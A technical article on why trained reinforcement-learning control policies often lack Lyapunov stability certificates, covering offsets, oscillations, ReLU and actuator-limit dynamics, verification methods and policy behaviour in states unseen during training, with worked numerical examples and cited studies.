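Dreamer V3 balanced the cart-pole with an average reward of 978.6 out of 1,000, but the Lyapunov exponent was 0.0249, so a small gap between two trajectories doubles about every 28 steps. The plotted trajectories kept circling in a region of high reward instead of converging to one state. Trajectories that converge to the same stable goal also approach each other, so the positive exponent is strong evidence against convergence, although a numerical estimate over 1,000 steps does not prove it.

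A negative Lyapunov exponent does not prove convergence to the goal. The loop x+ = 0.5x + 0.02 has an exponent of −0.69 but comes to rest at 0.04, so it misses a goal at 0. An attracting periodic orbit, or limit cycle, can also have a negative exponent.

Chaotic motion rules out a certificate for much the same reason as a periodic orbit does. Suppose there is a closed, bounded set of states that excludes the goal, and the loop never leaves this set once inside. A continuous V reaches its minimum over the set at some state. A certificate would require V to decrease on the next step, but the next state is also in the set, so V cannot be lower there.

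*Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (Franks, 2017) gives the general theory for continuous, invertible loops on a closed and bounded space. It calls a state chain recurrent if the loop can return to it with arbitrarily small jumps along the way. Every state on a periodic orbit is chain recurrent. Some continuous function always exists that falls at every state that is not chain recurrent and stays constant along each periodic orbit. Such a function can show that trajectories approach the chain recurrent states, but not that they reach the goal.

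When a policy has an internal memory, that memory is part of the system's state, so a Lyapunov function of the physical state alone would miss part of the motion. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that the memories of trained recurrent policies settle into limit cycles, in which the policy's actions reproduce the observations that drive the cycle. The researchers could extract these cycles from trained networks but not from random ones.

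### What smoothing changes

Mysore and colleagues developed a method called CAPS, which adds two penalties to the training objective. One penalizes differences between the actions at successive states, and the other penalizes differences between the actions at a state and at a randomly perturbed copy of it. They measured smoothness by the average frequency of the action signal, weighted by amplitude, so a lower score means a smoother signal. In the pendulum task with TD3, CAPS reduced the score from 0.044 to 0.006, but the average reward worsened from −153 to −173.

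They then flew quadrotor drones with a conventional PID controller, the best policy from an earlier project called Neuroflight, and ten CAPS policies.

| Controller in flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amps) | Smoothness score (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| CAPS, average | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The current was 79 per cent lower than with Neuroflight, and the reported reduction of almost 80 per cent in power consumption is based on that figure. But the tracking error was 79 per cent higher. The CAPS policies also had a simpler reward, so the penalties may not account for the whole difference.

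Later work has mostly tried to smooth the actions while losing less reward. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep only the penalty on changes between successive actions and increase its weight steadily during training, so that the policy can first learn the task. Across five tasks and two algorithms, the smoothness score, where lower is smoother, fell by 63.2 per cent on average without a loss of return. For the pendulum with SAC, it fell from 0.984 to 0.291, while the return barely changed, from −149.3 to −149.0. A policy's return is therefore a poor guide to how smooth it is. Ahn and colleagues also cite reports that penalising action changes through the reward, instead of directly in the policy's loss, can increase oscillation when rewards are rare.

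Ko, Goo and Hong (2026), in *DAMPER*, split each policy update into a part that improves the reward and a part that smooths the actions. They then remove any component of the smoothing part that works against the reward. Oscillation fell in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm, but some returns fell too. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) instead penalises actions that differ from those predicted from the preceding state. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) smooths the learned value estimate from which the policy learns, without changing the policy's objective.

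These methods can remove an oscillation by making the policy less steep. In the system x+ = x + 0.05u with u = −kx, reducing k from 45 to 30 turns a growing oscillation into convergence. But the studies assess smoothness and return, neither of which measures whether the state converges. Too much smoothing can even prevent convergence. With the same form of policy, the unstable system x+ = 1.2x + u converges only for k between 0.2 and 2.2. Successive actions differ by |k(0.2 − k)x|, which is zero at k = 0.2. The loop is then x+ = x, so the actions are perfectly smooth but the state stays where it starts.

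All these methods change the training, so they can't help a policy that is already fixed. An engineer can still filter its output, but Mysore and colleagues found that filters behaved unpredictably with trained networks. In their tracking task, two filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third led to a complete loss of control.

Even a well-behaved filter may only slow the oscillation. Suppose a filter averages the sign policy's last two outputs before applying them to the system x+ = x + 0.05u. The applied action cycles through 0, −1, 0 and 1 instead of jumping between −1 and 1, and the state spends two steps at 0.02 and two at −0.03. The action is smoother and each cycle takes four steps instead of two, but the state swings as far as before.

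## What do ReLU layers and actuator limits do to the dynamics near the goal?

A policy that is too steep near the goal makes the system overshoot, but a trained network has no single slope. With ReLU activations, it follows a different linear formula in each region of the state space. An actuator limit adds regions where the action is constant. If the goal lies inside one region, a short calculation usually shows whether it is stable. If several regions meet at the goal, the same calculation can give the wrong answer, and even a closed loop that converges may have no quadratic Lyapunov function.

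### How a network divides the state space

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, each layer, and so the whole network, computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The policy is therefore piecewise affine, meaning that the state space divides into finitely many regions with one affine formula in each. Neighbouring formulas agree on their shared boundary, so the policy is continuous, though its slope changes there. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* also proves the converse, that a finite ReLU network can represent any continuous piecewise-affine policy exactly.

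A motor cannot exceed its maximum torque, so something has to clip the network's output. For limits of −1 and 1, the clipped output is

sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

Clipping an action z to the range [−1, 1] is the same as computing ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. For z = 0.3 this gives 1.3 − 0 − 1 = 0.3, and for z = 2 it gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Clipping therefore works like two more ReLU neurons for each action. The clipped policy is still piecewise affine, with extra regions where the action stays at its limit. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) uses a similar identity to treat the limits as part of the network.

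Suppose the system without its policy is linear, x+ = Ax + Bu. In a region where the policy is u = Kx + k, the closed loop is

x+ = (A + BK)x + Bk,

so the loop is piecewise affine too. The pendulum's loop is not, because of the sine in its equation, but close to upright sin θ is almost equal to θ and the loop is almost linear within each region.

### When the goal lies inside one piece

To find the policy's formula at the goal, an engineer runs the network there and notes which neurons are on. For a network with two hidden layers, the slope is

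K = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where the matrices W contain the weights, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, use this product to compute the local slopes of a policy.

If the goal is a fixed point inside the piece, the constant Bk is zero and nearby states follow x+ = (A + BK)x exactly. If all eigenvalues of A + BK have absolute value below 1, the goal is asymptotically stable, and the Lyapunov equation from the first section gives a quadratic certificate for some neighbourhood. If any eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, the goal is unstable and no certificate exists.

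If the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue is exactly 1, part of the linear motion never shrinks, so the state does not converge to the goal from every nearby start. But the eigenvalues do not determine whether the goal is stable in this case. For example, 1 is the only eigenvalue of both the loop x+ = x and the loop x₁+ = x₁ + x₂, x₂+ = x₂, but the state stays where it is in the first and drifts away in the second whenever x₂ is not zero. For a nonlinear system, the eigenvalues do not determine convergence either. Both x+ = x − x³ and x+ = x + x³ have slope 1 at zero, but nearby states approach zero in the first and move away from it in the second.

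The eigenvalues describe only the piece that contains the goal, and this piece may be tiny. A larger region needs a verifier.

### When pieces meet at the goal

Boundaries between pieces have no thickness, so the goal would lie on one only by coincidence unless the network's design puts it there. If the network has no biases, every neuron's input is zero at the goal, so all the boundaries pass through it.

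The system x+ = x + u with the two-neuron policy u = −3 ReLU(x) + 1.4 ReLU(−x) is a small example. Its closed loop is

x+ = −2 ReLU(x) + 0.4 ReLU(−x),

which multiplies positive states by −2 and negative states by −0.4. From x = 1 the state goes to −2, 0.8, −1.6 and 0.64. Every two steps multiply it by 0.8, so it converges to zero from any start. The eigenvalue test cannot detect this. The piece on the right has multiplier −2 and looks unstable, and the piece on the left has multiplier −0.4 and looks stable.

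Every quadratic V(x) = px² fails as a certificate, because a positive state x moves to −2x, which raises V from px² to 4px². This happens at every positive state, however small, so shrinking the region does not help. A function that gives less weight to negative states works, such as V(x) = x for positive x and V(x) = 0.45|x| for negative x. From a positive state, V falls from x to 0.9x. A negative state moves to 0.4|x|, so V falls from 0.45|x| to 0.4|x|. Any weight between 0.4 and 0.5 would work.

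This V is a ReLU network with two neurons, so a learner that searches over neural networks could find it. Chen and colleagues used a richer class, in which V is a quadratic function of the current and next states, and that class also contains a certificate. With V equal to x² + (x+)², one step reduces V from 5x² to 4.64x² when x is positive and from 1.16x² to 0.8x² when x is negative.

With several state variables, eigenvalues can also suggest stability where there is none. Consider

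x₁+ = −0.3x₁ + x₂ + u,  x₂+ = −0.9x₁,

with the policy u = −1.5 ReLU(x₁). The loop has two pieces, which meet where x₁ = 0, and in both of them the eigenvalues have absolute value 0.949. Either piece alone would bring the state to zero. But from (1, 0.26) the state moves to (−1.54, −0.90), then to (−0.44, 1.39) and then to (1.52, 0.39). It is back on the same ray from the origin and 1.52 times as far out, so the growth repeats every three steps. The same happens from starting points arbitrarily close to zero, so the goal is unstable.

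A network without biases does have one advantage for certification, because doubling the state doubles the action. With a linear system and no actuator limit, trajectories look the same at every scale, and a goal that attracts nearby states attracts all states. If V scales in the same way, as the two-part V above does, a verifier only needs to check that V decreases on a closed surface around the goal, instead of on the ever smaller boxes otherwise needed near it.

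A small change in the network's biases can determine whether the loop converges to the goal. Suppose training moves the kink in the two-piece loop from 0 to −0.001, while the goal remains a fixed point and both slopes stay the same. The goal lies inside the piece with multiplier −2, so it is unstable, and nearby trajectories approach an orbit that alternates between 0.008 and −0.016. If the kink moves to 0.001, the goal lies inside the piece with multiplier −0.4 and every trajectory converges to it. A verifier has to use the network's exact biases to distinguish these cases.

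### What an actuator limit changes

Clipping can hide an unstable goal. If the system x+ = x + 0.05u from the previous section uses u = −60x, clipped to values between −1 and 1, the action reaches its limit at a distance of 1/60, or about 0.017, from the goal. Closer in, the closed loop is x+ = −2x, so the goal is unstable. Farther out, the state moves 0.05 per step in the direction of the goal. From 1.01, it reaches 0.01 in twenty steps, jumps to −0.02 and then alternates between 0.03 and −0.02 forever. Another orbit alternates between 0.025 and −0.025.

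Without the actuator limit, the distance from the goal would double at every step, and a single simulation would reveal the instability. But the limit is there, and trajectories from far away end up within 0.034 of the goal, so on a coarse plot they seem to converge. A verifier can miss the instability too. V(x) = x² falls at every state farther than 0.025 from the goal, so a verifier that leaves out an interval of radius 0.04 around the goal confirms the decrease everywhere else. That result is correct, but it doesn't cover the interval itself, where no certificate can exist because the multiplier at the goal is −2.

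If the system is unstable without control, the actuator limit also restricts the region of attraction. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* studies the system x+ = 1.5x + u, with actions between −1 and 1 and the policy u = −sat(1.5x). From any state within 2/3 of the goal, the policy reaches the goal in one step. Above 2/3, the closed loop is x+ = 1.5x − 1, which brings the state closer only while x is below 2. From x = 2 or beyond, no policy can bring the state closer to the goal, so no certificate can cover all states.

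V(x) = x² still certifies every interval from −r to r with r below 2. These intervals include states where the loop's slope is 1.5. That slope would make the goal unstable if the goal were in the same piece, but here the constant −1 outweighs it. The eigenvalues of pieces away from the goal therefore don't determine whether states in those pieces converge.

The paper uses this system to show that clipping can be worthwhile. For starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1, the clipped policy provably has a lower discounted sum of squared states than every linear controller that respects the limits, including those with internal memory. A linear controller can stay within the limits from every start only if the slope of its first action is at most 1 in absolute value. The network can have a slope of 1.5 near the goal because it clips the action farther out.

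### Corners in the Lyapunov function

The discrete-time convergence proof only requires V to be continuous, so a V with a corner, like the two-part function above, is as valid as a smooth one. In continuous time, V must have a negative rate of change, which is the gradient of V multiplied by the state's velocity, but V has no gradient at a corner.

Consider V = |x₁| + |x₂| for the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂,  dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − x₂.

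At the state (0, 1) the velocity is (2, −1), so |x₁| starts to grow at rate 2 while |x₂| shrinks at rate 1, and V rises at rate 1. A program that sets the slope of |x₁| to zero at x₁ = 0 would compute a rate of −1 and miss the violation.

Clarke's generalised gradient avoids this error. It contains every gradient that V has immediately beside the corner, and all their weighted averages. Here the slope in x₁ can be any number from −1 to 1, which gives rates from −3 to 1. Requiring the largest rate to be negative is a safe condition, and this V correctly fails it because its largest rate is 1. The system is still stable, which can be proved using x₁² + x₂² instead.

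A kink in the policy causes no such difficulty if V is smooth, because V's rate of change depends on the policy's output and not on its slope. The eigenvalue test does depend on the slope. For a ReLU exactly at its kink, *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* allows any number between 0 and 1 as a generalised derivative. In the two-piece loop above, the generalised slopes at the goal run from −2 to −0.4. This range includes both stable and unstable values, so the test cannot determine whether the goal is stable. Policies that jump between actions are harder to treat in continuous time, because the velocity has no single value at the jump. A safe condition then has to cover every mixture of the velocities on either side.

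### The cost of many pieces

In a system with two state variables, each neuron in a policy's first layer switches on or off along a straight line, so 50 neurons can cut the plane into at most 1,276 pieces. A second layer of 50 neurons can cut each of those into as many as 1,276 more, for a total of about 1.6 million. With twelve state variables, the first layer alone can create about 172 billion pieces. A trained network may have far fewer, but an engineer cannot count on being able to list them all. Even a complete list would not always show whether the system is stable, because no algorithm can decide stability for all linear systems with clipped feedback.

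Mixed-integer programming doesn't need such a list, but it needs an on-off variable for every neuron. If V is also a ReLU network, each of its neurons needs two, because the decrease condition contains both V(x) and V(x+). In experiments by Schwan and colleagues, solving time grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. They point out that the number of on-off variables does not depend on the number of state variables.

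Fabiani and Goulart measured similar effects on simulated chains of masses connected by springs. With 40 hidden neurons, one of their computations took 13 seconds for a system with one control input and 225 seconds for the same system with two. With 60 hidden neurons and two inputs, adding masses increased the time only from 825 to 1,083 seconds. Mixed-integer verification is therefore most useful for small networks, even if the system has too many state variables for a verifier that splits the state space into boxes.

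Both groups verified networks that imitate model predictive control, using the original controller as a reference. Fabiani and Goulart compute the largest error between the network's action and the original controller's, and how quickly that error changes between states. If the largest error is small enough, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the goal. If the error also changes slowly enough near the goal, the state converges to the goal itself. This second condition limits the slopes of all pieces near the goal, so it can work even when several pieces meet there. But a constant error would satisfy it, so the network must also output the right action at the goal.

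In all six of Fabiani and Goulart's test cases, the largest error was small enough to guarantee convergence to a neighbourhood of the goal. In two cases, the error changed too quickly near the goal, by up to 1.49 and 0.8 per unit of distance, against limits of 0.14 and 0.1. The simulated costs of these two policies were still within about 0.001 per cent of the original controller's, which Fabiani and Goulart take as a sign that their conditions are stricter than necessary. But they stopped each simulation once the state was within 0.001 of the goal, so the costs are weak evidence of how the loops behave closer in.

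Schwan and colleagues found these conditions hard to meet for a system with two state variables. To guarantee convergence to the goal, the largest error had to be below 0.001, which none of their networks achieved. They had more success with a direct test that uses the original controller's optimal cost as V and checks whether V falls under the network. This test certified asymptotic stability even for some very small networks. It failed for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which Schwan and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. Since the test tries only one V, a different V might still show that these loops are stable.

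Another method avoids kinks at the goal by replacing the policy there. It starts with a controller for a power converter that tolerates disturbances of up to 0.1 in its action. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons imitates this controller with an error of at most 0.073. Because the error is within the tolerance, the state must reach a small set around the goal, where a linear controller takes over and brings it to the goal. If the policy can't be changed after training, this switch isn't possible, and the proof shows only that the state reaches the small set.

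### Tests that do not track each piece

Some methods replace each neuron with inequalities that its input z and output y always satisfy, then search for a quadratic V by semidefinite programming. This adds a few unknowns per neuron instead of an on-off choice. For a ReLU, the simplest constraint is that y lies between 0 and z. Many other functions also satisfy it, including one that always outputs zero, and the certificate has to hold for all of them.

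For the unstable system x+ = 1.2x + u with the policy u = −0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(−x), the closed loop is x+ = 0.5x. But the simple description of ReLU allows both neurons to output zero at the same time, which would make the loop x+ = 1.2x, so no quadratic V passes the test. In general, the stability test in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* cannot succeed with ordinary ReLUs if the system is unstable and the policy acts only through its neurons. The test therefore cannot certify such policies for many of the tasks that most need a controller, such as balancing a pendulum.

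The paper's own example uses the same system and almost the same policy, but with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.5 instead of setting them to zero. The neurons can therefore never all switch off, and the method finds V(x) = 1.357x² as an upper bound on the discounted cost. The exact cost is 1.079x², so the bound is 26 per cent too high, but V still falls at every step.

A tighter description can also help with ordinary ReLUs. The relations y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 exactly describe a ReLU with input z and output y. In the example above, both outputs can be zero only if 0 ≥ x and 0 ≥ −x, which holds only at the goal. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024) build a stability test from such polynomial relations in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*, but caution that a failed test allows no conclusion about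 stability.

*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) combines Lyapunov conditions with constraints that link several ReLUs. It cites Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2023), who strengthened the circle and Popov criteria, two classical stability tests, for ReLU networks. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) uses constraints that link a neuron's inputs and outputs at different times. It covers only a single ReLU and leaves networks with several for future work.

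### Smooth activations

Networks with smooth activations such as tanh have a well-defined slope everywhere, including at the goal. If the goal is a fixed point and the system's equations are also smooth, the eigenvalues at the goal determine whether it is locally stable, unless the largest has absolute value exactly 1. They do not determine how far from the goal that stability extends. For example, the loop x+ = 0.5x + x² has slope 0.5 at the goal, x = 0, but it has another fixed point at x = 0.5, and states above 0.5 move away. An engineer still needs a verifier to find out how large the certified set can be.

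Mixed-integer programming cannot represent tanh exactly, because tanh has no linear pieces. With other verifiers, it is still difficult to confirm that V decreases near the goal, and the smoothness of tanh doesn't remove offsets.

The oscillation can also persist with a smooth limit on the action. If u = −tanh(60x) replaces the clipped policy in x+ = x + 0.05u, the multiplier at the goal is still −2, and the state settles into alternating between about 0.0215 and −0.0215.

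Smoothing a ReLU policy after training can make a stable goal unstable. The softplus function, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, approaches the ReLU as β increases, but its slope at zero is always one half. Suppose softplus replaces both ReLUs in the policy u = −3 ReLU(x) + 1.4 ReLU(−x), and a small constant keeps the output zero at the goal. The policy's slope there is then −1.5 − 0.7 = −2.2, so the loop x+ = x + u has a multiplier of −1.2 at the goal for every β and no longer converges, although the original loop did.

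Some systems cannot be stabilised by any ReLU or tanh policy. Dai and colleagues mention the unicycle, which no policy of limited steepness can stabilise, and networks built from these activations all have limited steepness.

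## What does a policy do in states it never met in training?

Offsets and oscillations rule out a Lyapunov function V at or near the goal. The search for V can also fail farther from the goal, at states the system never visited during training. The network still returns an action for these states, but no training episode tested it.

### Visited states and certified states

Training weights each state by how often the system visits it, whereas a certificate applies equally to every state in its region. Suppose a trained policy gives the closed loop x+ = 0.5x, with the goal at 0, and 200-step episodes start evenly spread between −1 and 1. Without exploration noise, the system can be more than 0.5 from the goal only at the start of an episode. States that far out fill half of the interval but make up only 1 in 400 of those visited. About 97 per cent of visited states lie within 0.01 of the goal.

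As a policy improves, it collects data from a narrower range of states, because it stops visiting those it has learned to avoid. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) compares two robot policies with similar success rates in the familiar setting. One started from a single demonstration and improved through reinforcement learning, and the other imitated 50 human demonstrations. The reinforcement learning policy visited only a narrow region around its demonstration. When the position shifted by 5 centimetres, it succeeded in 51.0 per cent of trials, compared with 89.3 per cent for the imitating policy. At 10 centimetres, the rates were 18.3 and 72.3 per cent. The paper attributes the gap to the range of states in the data and to the way humans move, not to the form of the policy.

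When a state has several variables, the training data may include every value of each variable but miss some combinations. Suppose a policy returns a pendulum to upright from rest without overshooting. The rod always moves towards upright, so the data contain tilts to the right and motion to the right, but never both at once. In a box of tilts and velocities centred on the goal, the combinations in which the rod is falling away from upright take up half of the area, and they are the hardest to recover from.

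In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained a ReLU policy to balance a pole on a cart. All four state variables started within 0.08 of zero, and an episode ended when the cart was more than 0.2 metres from the centre or the pole tilted by more than 0.2 radians. A box that extends to 0.2 in every variable has 39 times the volume of the box of starting states. The policy never had to act beyond 0.2 in position or angle during training, but the system can still reach those states afterwards. When they trained a policy on a simplified linear model and simulated it on a more detailed one, the cart went past the 0.2-metre limit.

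### A policy that stays flat outside its data

Take the unstable system x+ = 1.2x + u with an actuator that allows actions between −2 and 2. Training starts only from states between −1 and 1 and produces the policy u = −0.7x there. The resulting loop, x+ = 0.5x, never leaves this interval, so the training data contain no states outside it. Suppose the network's action stays at −0.7 for every x above 1 and at 0.7 for every x below −1.

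When x is above 1, the closed loop is x+ = 1.2x − 0.7, which moves the state toward zero only if x is below 3.5. From 3.4 the state moves to 3.38 and eventually reaches the goal, but from 3.6 it moves to 3.62 and never returns. V(x) = x² proves convergence for all states less than 3.5 from the goal. No other V can prove more, because 3.5 is a fixed point. A check that requires V to decrease everywhere between −4 and 4 fails at x = 4, for example, because the next state is 4.1.

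With the actuator at full strength, the loop is x+ = 1.2x − 2, which brings the state closer to zero from anywhere between 3.5 and 10. The failure in that range is therefore due to the policy. From 10 onwards, the actuator is too weak for any policy to bring the state closer to zero.

This policy has the same training cost as any other that takes the same actions between −1 and 1. The table compares three of these policies, whose actions are mirrored for negative x.

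| Action for x above 1 | Action at x = 5 | Converges from distances below |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7x, down to the limit of −2 | −2 | 10 |
| −0.7 | −0.7 | 3.5 |
| −0.7 + 0.3(x − 1) | 0.5 | 2 |

### How ReLU policies extrapolate

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and applies one affine formula in each, so some regions extend to infinity. Along any ray from the origin, the policy eventually enters one of these regions and follows the same formula from there on. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the ray leaves the data. They trained networks to reproduce nonlinear functions, and straight lines fitted to the outputs beyond the training range always explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, they also proved that the slope along each ray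 approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. That constant depends on the training data, which include no points farther out that could correct it.

If the actuator has a limit, any nonzero slope eventually takes the action to one end of its range, so far from the goal the policy pushes with full force in either the right or the wrong direction. The last policy in the table starts pushing outward at x = 3.33 and reaches full force at x = 10. With several state variables, the direction may be right along one ray and wrong along another.

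Xu and colleagues also prove that a very wide network learns the correct function everywhere if that function is linear and the data surround the origin in every direction. The errors were much larger when the data held one variable constant or restricted some variables to one sign. The theorem implies that a wide ReLU network fitted to the line −0.7x on both sides of zero would continue the line, so the flat policy is not inevitable. But the proof assumes that the network learns from correct outputs, which reinforcement learning does not have, and many good policies, such as those that swing up a pendulum, are not linear.

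Other activations extrapolate differently. The output of a tanh neuron levels off, and the policy u = −0.7 tanh(x) behaves much like the flat one, converging from distances up to about 3.49. A single GELU neuron, a smooth relative of the ReLU, approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a network of GELU neurons whose output diverged on both sides.

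### Directions that training never explored

Missing data can also make the goal itself unstable. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) studies linear policies u = Kx trained by gradient descent on the cost, starting from K = 0. It proves that the final policy outputs exactly zero in any direction perpendicular to all the states visited in training, because every row of the gradient is a combination of those states, so no update can add a response in a perpendicular direction.

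Consider two copies of the unstable system,

x₁+ = 1.2x₁ + u₁,  x₂+ = 1.2x₂ + u₂,

with every training episode starting at x₂ = 0. Gradient descent can learn u₁ = −1.2x₁, which brings x₁ to zero in one step and gives the lowest possible training cost if actions are free. But x₂ stays at zero throughout training, so u₂ never learns to respond to it. Any nonzero x₂, however small, then grows by 20 per cent per step. The goal is unstable, and no region around it is small enough for a certificate. The theorem assumes exact gradients without exploration noise. Random actions in u₂ would move x₂ away from zero and supply the missing data.

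Some systems pass through all directions from a single starting state without any noise. Razin and colleagues analysed one that moves each variable's value to the next variable at every step. With five variables and episodes of 45 steps, their bound limits the policy's squared error in unseen directions to 2.6 per cent of the error of a policy that ignores them.

They found something similar with ReLU policies for a pendulum and a quadcopter. An untrained network outputs almost no action, so both systems fall at first and training covers low positions. The trained policies brought both systems close to their targets even from starting positions lower than those used in training. By changing the training objective, the researchers also produced policies that did well from the training starts but poorly from the lower ones. Good results from the training starts therefore don't guarantee good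 behaviour elsewhere, although ordinary training happened to produce it here.

### Tests from unusual starting states

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested how simulated walking robots cope with unfamiliar starting poses. They used the TD3 algorithm to train policies from the usual narrow range of starting joint angles, then tested them from angles spread over part or all of each joint's range. For comparison, they trained other policies from the wider ranges. They averaged the rewards over ten training runs.

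| Robot | Share of joint range in the test | Reward after narrow training | Reward after matching wide training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 30% | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D | 100% | 10 | 585 |
| Hopper | 40% | 397 | 995 |
| Ant | 100% | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 2,118 | 2,002 |

The Walker2D policy earned 2,459 from its usual starts but only 10 from starts across the full joint range. Many of these wider starts are probably hard for any policy, since even the one trained on them earned only 585. But the gap between 585 and 10 is due to the narrow training. The HalfCheetah policy lost no reward, and Reda and colleagues suggest this is because HalfCheetah settles into similar positions after a fall, whatever the starting angles.

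*RoboRecover* (2026) reports a similar gap for six recent robot policies. All of them completed at least 85.17 per cent of trials from standard starting states. When trials began from states in which an earlier run had gone off course, the best policy succeeded in only 64.40 per cent. The benchmark is not specific to reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about policies trained that way.

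Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of states: on-policy states, which the trained policy visits; off-policy states, which only other policies would reach; and states that no policy can reach from the usual starts. A certified region can contain all three kinds. They trained a network to play the video game Amidar, in which the player scores by filling in line segments. In one example, filling in a single segment in advance cut the score to about a tenth, even though it left the player closer to finishing the level.

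The network also consistently overestimated its future reward from off-policy and unreachable states. If the same happens in a control task, a Lyapunov candidate based on the learned value function will be too low at unvisited states. The candidate may then rise when the system moves from an unvisited state to a familiar one, even if the policy handles both well. A check at such a state may therefore fail because of the candidate, not the policy. This evidence comes from one video game, so it doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in control tasks.

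None of these tests measures convergence, and a lower reward or success rate still leaves many starting states from which the policy works.

### Shrinking the certified region

If the policy is fixed, the simplest remedy is to certify a smaller set by requiring V to decrease only where V is below some level ρ. In the flat example, V(x) = x² fails on the box from −4 to 4 but passes for ρ = 12.25, which restricts x to between −3.5 and 3.5.

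Yang and colleagues find the largest such level by bisection, which works because a V that passes for one level also passes for every lower one. In a search between 0 and 16, levels 8 and 12 pass, while 14, 13 and 12.5 fail. After these five checks, the engineer has a certificate for all states within 3.46 of the goal, 99 per cent of the true limit.

With more variables, how much an unvisited bad state shrinks the certified region depends on the shape of V. Suppose a system converges from every start at rest (x₂ = 0) within a distance of 1 from the goal, but not from the unvisited state (0, 0.3). With V(x) = x₁² + x₂², the level ρ cannot exceed 0.09, so the certificate covers starts at rest only up to a distance of 0.3. The function x₁² + 20x₂² equals 1.8 at the bad state, so it could cover all the starts at rest, provided it decreases throughout the sublevel set that contains them. A search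 for V should therefore favour sublevel sets that follow the visited states.

Shrinking the region can remove very little of it. The region that Chen and colleagues had to shrink for their quadratic V kept 79 per cent of its area. The loss is much larger in the flat example, where the certified interval is 35 per cent as long as the recoverable one. If the state consists of several independent copies of that system, the certified share of the volume is 12 per cent for two copies, 1.5 per cent for four and 0.0003 per cent for twelve.

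Even a small certified set is useful if it contains every state in which the controller will start and the system stays inside it despite disturbances. If a disturbance can add up to 0.5 to the state at each step of the flat example, the policy can keep the state bounded only from distances up to 1, whereas the actuator at full strength could do so from up to 7.5. The original certificate for distances up to 3.5 would then be misleading. A certified set is also of little use if it is barely larger than the neighbourhood of the goal that the verifier excluded.

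### Overriding the policy away from its data

Another remedy keeps the weights but replaces some of the actions. Dawson and colleagues describe a filter that uses a function V which some permitted action can always decrease. At each state, the filter chooses the action closest to the policy's own among those that decrease V fast enough. If the filter in the flat example must reduce the distance from the goal by at least 2 per cent per step, it keeps the policy's actions up to x = 3.18. Beyond that it applies −0.22x, which reaches the actuator's limit at 9.09. The certified interval grows from 3.5 to 9.09 on each side, but the proof covers the policy and filter together, not the original closed loop.

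*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) combines a trained policy with a fallback policy. In its cart-pole example, the fallback applies maximum force against the cart's motion when the cart is both moving fast and away from the centre. Such a rule needs no training data, but an engineer has to design one for each system.

### Training from wider starting states

An engineer who can still train the policy can vary its starting states. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found that standard benchmarks produce policies that work only around particular trajectories, and that training from diverse starting states lets the system recover from large disturbances. In the game experiments by Witty and colleagues, beginning each training episode with 50 random actions almost doubled the reward the policy earned when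 it started from states taken from human play.

In most of the tasks that Reda and colleagues studied, when episodes started from a wider range of states, training needed more data and ended with a lower reward. The range also has to match what the actuator can do. In the flat example, training from states up to 9 would reveal that an action of −0.7 is too weak, but episodes that start beyond 10 would fail under every policy.

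## What can still be proved about a policy that only gets close to the goal?

A policy that rests beside the goal or keeps moving around it has no Lyapunov function at the goal. An engineer may still be able to prove that the policy brings the system close to the goal and keeps it there, which is often enough. The guarantees differ mainly in whether the system has to stay near the goal after arriving. Some published theorems do not hold as printed.

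### Decrease outside a small set

The simplest approach is to exempt a small open set E around the goal from the decrease condition. Suppose V decreases at every state outside E in a certified sublevel set, and all successors stay in the checked region. Then every trajectory that starts at a state x in the sublevel set reaches E. Outside E, V drops by at least some fixed d > 0 per step, so staying there for more than V(x)/d steps would make V negative.

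This argument proves that the state reaches E, but not that it stays there. For the earlier system x+ = x + 0.05u with u = −60x, clipped at −1 and 1, E can be the interval within 0.026 of the goal, because V(x) = x² decreases at every step that starts farther out. But the state can alternate forever between 0.03, which is outside E, and −0.02, which is inside it.

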